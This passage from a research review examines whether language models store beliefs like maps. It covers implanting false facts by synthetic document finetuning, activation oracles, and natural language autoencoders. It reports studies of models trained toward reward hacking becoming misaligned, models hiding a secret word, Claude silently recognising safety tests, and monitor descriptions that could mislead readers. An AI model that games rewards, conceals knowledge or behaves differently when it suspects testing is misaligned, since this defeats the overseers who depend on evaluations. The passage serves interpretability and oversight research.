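Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got edits to spread much further. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and implications. A language model turned this description into varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then criticised and revised them. The researchers trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They call this method synthetic document finetuning.

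They compared it with two other methods. One was the most persuasive of 20 system prompts that Claude had written for each fact. The other was AlphaEdit, which they applied to every claim in the description.

They measured the depth of a belief in three ways, starting with how far it spread. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also consider that temperature when describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating the cost of maintaining the ovens. Models trained on documents generally did so, except on the least plausible facts. A false law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Beliefs introduced by prompts also spread well, but those introduced by AlphaEdit spread poorly.

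The second measure was whether the model kept the belief when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had another model argue against the belief over four turns. Beliefs from documents mostly survived, but those from prompts often did not. Longer reasoning made little difference in a further test with Qwen3-32B.

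For the third measure, they trained a linear truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Facts implanted by documents or prompts usually passed, except for the most implausible ones. But the prompted models often gave up these beliefs when challenged, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief is stable.

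Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any single direction could separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different subject, and added 20 subjects with no implanted facts. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result for facts implanted by documents |
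|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The probe missed all of them |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | The probe detected them |
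| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The probe detected them |

Detection by a probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe could have been detecting the documents' style.

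The contrast with AlphaEdit is the most useful result for the question of format. Both methods started from the same description and the same model, but only the documents produced beliefs that carried over to related facts. AlphaEdit's failure therefore doesn't show that Llama can't update related facts together.

The documents' success doesn't show that the model has a map either, because the descriptions they were based on already included implications, so training could have stored many separate sentences in the model. In the researchers' comparisons, varied documents also spread a belief better than paraphrases of the description. We would expect this if the model learned the consequences one by one, but moving an item on a map may also take varied evidence. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise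 a text. If the model used a single map for both tasks, it would apply the same law of gravity in each.

### Changes in the wrong places

Training a model on documents can also change beliefs unrelated to those documents. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that mentioned invented companies and other made-up things. Qwen3-14B became more likely to treat unrelated inventions as real. The probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. When the researchers implanted five ordinary false facts instead, the gap between the probabilities for real and made-up things fell from 87 to 67 points.

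Much of this came from the training method. Nutter and colleagues also trained the model on the documents before the stage that turns it into a chatbot, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. With this method, the gap for false facts fell only to 81 points, although the false beliefs were slightly weaker.

In these experiments, one round of training changed many claims at once, as moving an item on a map would, but the claims had no relevant connection to each other. A large number of changed claims is therefore not enough to show that a model stores beliefs like a map. The changed claims must also depend on the edited fact.

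Old associations can survive this kind of training too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models described it favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to do it, apparently because the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour remained. Documents steered later learning predictably only when they added new associations and did not have to override old ones.

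Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied a case where learning one fact should change others. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and trained models on facts such as "Paris goes with the crab", without mentioning continents. They then checked whether a model also matched Munich, which is also in Europe, with the crab. Across 70 relations, success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation, such as a place's continent, before training. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the relation and for three other factors.

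If a model stored every fact about Paris separately from every fact about Munich, it would be hard to explain why learning about one city changed its answer about the other. A shared, reusable part meaning "in Europe" would explain it, and so would a map-like representation that places both cities in the same region.

### A test that could separate the explanations

When a change fails to spread, researchers first need to rule out a poor edit. They could check that no prompt brings back the old answer, that the new fact holds when its subject goes by another name and when the question is reversed, and that the model can draw the consequences when the fact is in its prompt. If all these checks passed and the consequences still didn't follow from the edit, that would be much better evidence that the model stores the fact and its consequences separately than most failures on RippleEdits are.

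When a change does spread, researchers still need to measure whether the model's representation of position has moved and whether the consequences depend on that representation. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) makes a partial start by listing the internal features that change when the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared. But the word "Rome" alone could activate the new features, so they don't show that the model has given the tower new coordinates.

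A researcher could fit a probe for latitude and longitude on other places, make the edit, and then use the probe to read the tower's position from its name alone. The position should move from about 49° north and 2° east to 42° north and 12° east. A label such as "in Italy" could produce a similar reading, so the researcher could next take an unedited model and change the encoded coordinates directly to an unnamed point in the Atlantic, 40° north and 15° west. The model's answers should then change from no to yes when it is asked whether the tower is west of Dublin, south of Bordeaux, and nearer to Lisbon than to Paris. The model would have no stored sentence about a tower in the Atlantic from which to infer these answers.

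A failure here would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have found coordinates that the model doesn't use, or the edit might have moved the representation off the curved surface on which real places lie. In a model that places the tower in Rome, the researcher could also remove the signal for "Rome" or "Italy" in later layers but keep the coordinates. The model's answers about distance should then fail if it infers them from the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but not if it reads them from a map.

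## Translating activations into English

A researcher using a probe to find out where a model places the Eiffel Tower has to decide in advance to look for a latitude. Two newer methods instead train one language model to describe another's activations in English. An activation oracle answers the researcher's questions about the activations. A natural language autoencoder needs no question, so it is closer to the open-ended log of attitudes that Chalmers called for.

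### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model whose activations it will read. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and a placeholder token for each activation. In the three open models, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer:

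new h = h + |h|·v/|v|

This rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. The oracle is then trained on about a million examples.

| Task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the words before or after the activation | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about the text | 336,000 | Labels from seven existing datasets |
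| Answer a question about the target's instructions | 64,000 | A model that could read those instructions |

None of these labels records what the target believes. One of the seven datasets consists of Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. For "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", the correct answer is "no" because the sentence is false, whether or not the target believes it. Unlike a probe, an oracle knows some geography before its training begins, so it could learn to recover the sentence from the activation and then use that knowledge to judge whether the sentence is true.

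Anthropic's summary of the work gives a similar example. A target model may represent several details about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to predict where users come from might infer this itself from those details.

The question also sets the format of the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and compares the scores of the two words. This produces one of the two answers even if the target model has only a vague impression that the text is artificial.

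The best evidence that oracles read something from the activations comes from facts that researchers taught the target after making the copy, because the oracle can't have learned them beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues trained targets on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the targets only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and Claude's oracle answered 35% correctly. On models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it, an oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the open models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

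Wrong answers from these methods are hard to spot. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect the knowledge of the model writing them more than that of the target model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness as continuing problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) found that an oracle's rating of its own confidence was not a useful sign of whether its answer was right, but agreement among twenty sampled answers was.

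### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the labels with a round trip. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both made from copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short English description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce

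loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

where |h − ĥ| is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

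Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. As with R², 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each used activations from one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

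The loss doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore begin by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this style. The descriptions therefore get their form, a few short statements in English, from Claude's summaries of the text rather than from anything researchers found in the activations.

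### A rabbit, a reward and a safety test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions partly by editing them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of Claude's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation, Claude rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

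This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change in Claude's plans. But because the researchers changed the carrots and the house by hand, it doesn't show that the plan updates as a whole, as a map would. The edit may also have simply made the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". Claude's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that comes before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the edited state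 could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards certain outputs, since either would respond to the same steering. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the original researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that Claude recognised safety tests without mentioning it. The descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Steering Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

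The researchers counted a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions referred to a test, so these percentages don't measure how confident Claude was. Šekrst and Geld add that a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to the comparisons in the same way as a belief about being tested. The two transcripts that the method flagged out of 50 real coding transcripts support their point, because both were conversations about designing evaluations in which Claude was not being evaluated.

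### Right theme, wrong details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the target has just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from summer 2026, found that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

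The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though a false claim should make the activation harder to rebuild. Removing true claims did hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. "How robust are natural language autoencoders" suggests why the rate didn't fall. The paper trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

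| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and their errors may have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn. Either would allow it to reconstruct activations well from bad descriptions. These NLAs were also small, and much less accurate than Anthropic's even when they started from ordinary summaries.

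*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify what a description means to a human reader. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "mouse" and "rabbit" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but the descriptions will mislead people who read them.

Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions. A language model judge read an NLA description of an activation from near the end of a conversation, then had to pick out a true account of the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the true account beat 86% of them on average. When the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed, the description closed only 12% of the gap between the judge's score with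 an irrelevant description and a perfect score. With the transcript, the judge closed nearly all of that gap. On Gemma-3-12B, the description closed about 25% of the gap. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, at 19%, though Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text", which is not how its makers trained it.

In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, and the judge had to decide whether the hint had caused the answer. The judge can't tell from the transcript alone, so an NLA could help. A linear probe on the activation predicted the hint's effect with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model and the questions, but none of the 1,095 NLA descriptions mentioned a hint.

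In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that their NLAs for Qwen3-8B stopped improving early in training at showing whether a hint had misled the model. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe found some of this information, although in different models and on a different task, so the limit may lie in the NLAs' descriptions rather than the activations.

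In a more favourable result, Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B usually identified a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions evidently made information usable that the model could not produce when prompted directly. As with the Irish user, though, the verbalizer might have inferred the answers itself.

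False claims became less common when training ended with a short period of rewarding claims that a judge could verify against the text. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The method also can't check claims about what the model believes, because the text doesn't contain the answers.

### A map described in sentences

An NLA can output only text, so its descriptions are sentences made of reusable words, whatever format the target uses. The sentences in a description are therefore not evidence that the target also uses sentences.

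Suppose an activation stores the locations of ten cities as 20 coordinates. The verbalizer could write a sentence for each city, such as "Oslo is at 59.9° north and 10.8° east", and the reconstructor could turn these sentences back into coordinates. The FVE would be close to 1, although the activation stores no sentences. Now suppose the activation instead stores 90 separate marks for claims such as "Oslo is north of Rome". If the marks are consistent, the verbalizer could list the cities from north to south, and the reconstructor could work out all 90 marks from their order. The FVE would again be close to 1, although the list is more like a map than the marks are.

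The method is limited because the models at either end can convert one format into another, just as a person can describe a map over the telephone to someone who then draws it. An oracle can also convert formats, so it could answer "yes" to "Is Oslo north of Rome?" from either store.

In one check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on their meaning rather than on a code hidden in the wording. This result is compatible with both sentences and maps, because a description of a map also keeps its meaning when translated. The researchers acknowledge that NLAs give no insight into the geometry of representations.

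*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) suggests what NLA descriptions leave out. It applied NLAs to vectors built by analogy. The classic example is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should land near "queen". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. They identified roughly where the vector lay but not the relations that led there, which would distinguish a map from a set of labels.

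### What the missing variance might contain

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, but the description hasn't necessarily missed 30% of the model's beliefs. Variance measures how much activations differ from one another, whatever the reason, so the unexplained part could include the exact wording of the text, a token's position, grammatical details, or information from earlier layers that later layers don't use.

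The explained part need not be mostly belief either. An NLA description usually ends with a paragraph about the last token. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA trained using only that paragraph from Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version. Much of the score may therefore come from identifying the current word and what is likely to follow it. *NLA explanations can be shortened* suggests a mild penalty on length to discourage spurious claims in the rest of the description.

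Conversely, a description could omit an important belief and barely lower the FVE. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, the truth direction for one-step sums accounted for only 1.0% of the variation. Leaving out whether a sum was correct would therefore lower the FVE by at most 0.01, even though this is the information a truth probe is trained to detect.

Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of this problem during training. Their NLAs became worse at revealing a text's historical period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction improved. They suggest that this information was in the activations but contributed too little to the score, so other content displaced it.

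*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests claims one at a time by reversing each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. This is more informative than one overall score, but it measures how much the reconstructor relies on a claim, not whether the target does.

### Do exact numbers survive?

Precise quantities matter for identifying a belief's format because a map is made up of them. If NLAs preserve names and themes but lose coordinates, they will make a map look like a loose collection of labels.

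Translating activations into English may lose some information. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) gave 540 counting problems in ordinary language to Qwen3-8B. The model stated the right number 88.7% of the time, but rounding a linear probe's estimate gave the right number 96.3% of the time. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read exact numbers from a model's last layer even when the model failed to state them. A verbalizer starts as a copy of a language model, so it may have the same weakness.

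A good test would use a quantity that the target has to work out from its prompt, such as the mean of a long list of random numbers, which Sarfati and colleagues could read from Llama's activations. City names would make a poor test because the reconstructor can supply the latitude from its own knowledge if the description contains "Oslo". A researcher could train a probe for the mean on the original activations, freeze its weights, and apply it to the reconstructed activations. If lists with means of 450 and 470 then give the same reading, the round trip has lost the difference between them.

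The descriptions might also quote numbers from the list, which would let the reconstructor estimate the mean from them. If the list has a standard deviation of 100, the average of 25 quoted numbers has a typical error of 100/√25 = 20. The researcher should therefore delete the quoted numbers, or count only accuracy better than those numbers alone would allow.

The next step would be to put the reconstructed activation back into the target model and check both the mean and the spread of the model's predictions. If the description specifies only that the numbers are in the hundreds, the reconstructor minimizes its squared error by averaging all the activations that fit it. This may spread the predictions too widely, as straight-line steering did.

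If the exact mean is lost, the limits of English may not be the cause, since digits can express 450 and 470. To find the cause, the researcher could write the correct mean into the description by hand. If the reconstruction then gives the right reading, the verbalizer had left the number out. If it still doesn't, the reconstructor can't turn the number back into the target's representation of it, and the researcher could next try training the reconstructor on descriptions with exact numbers.
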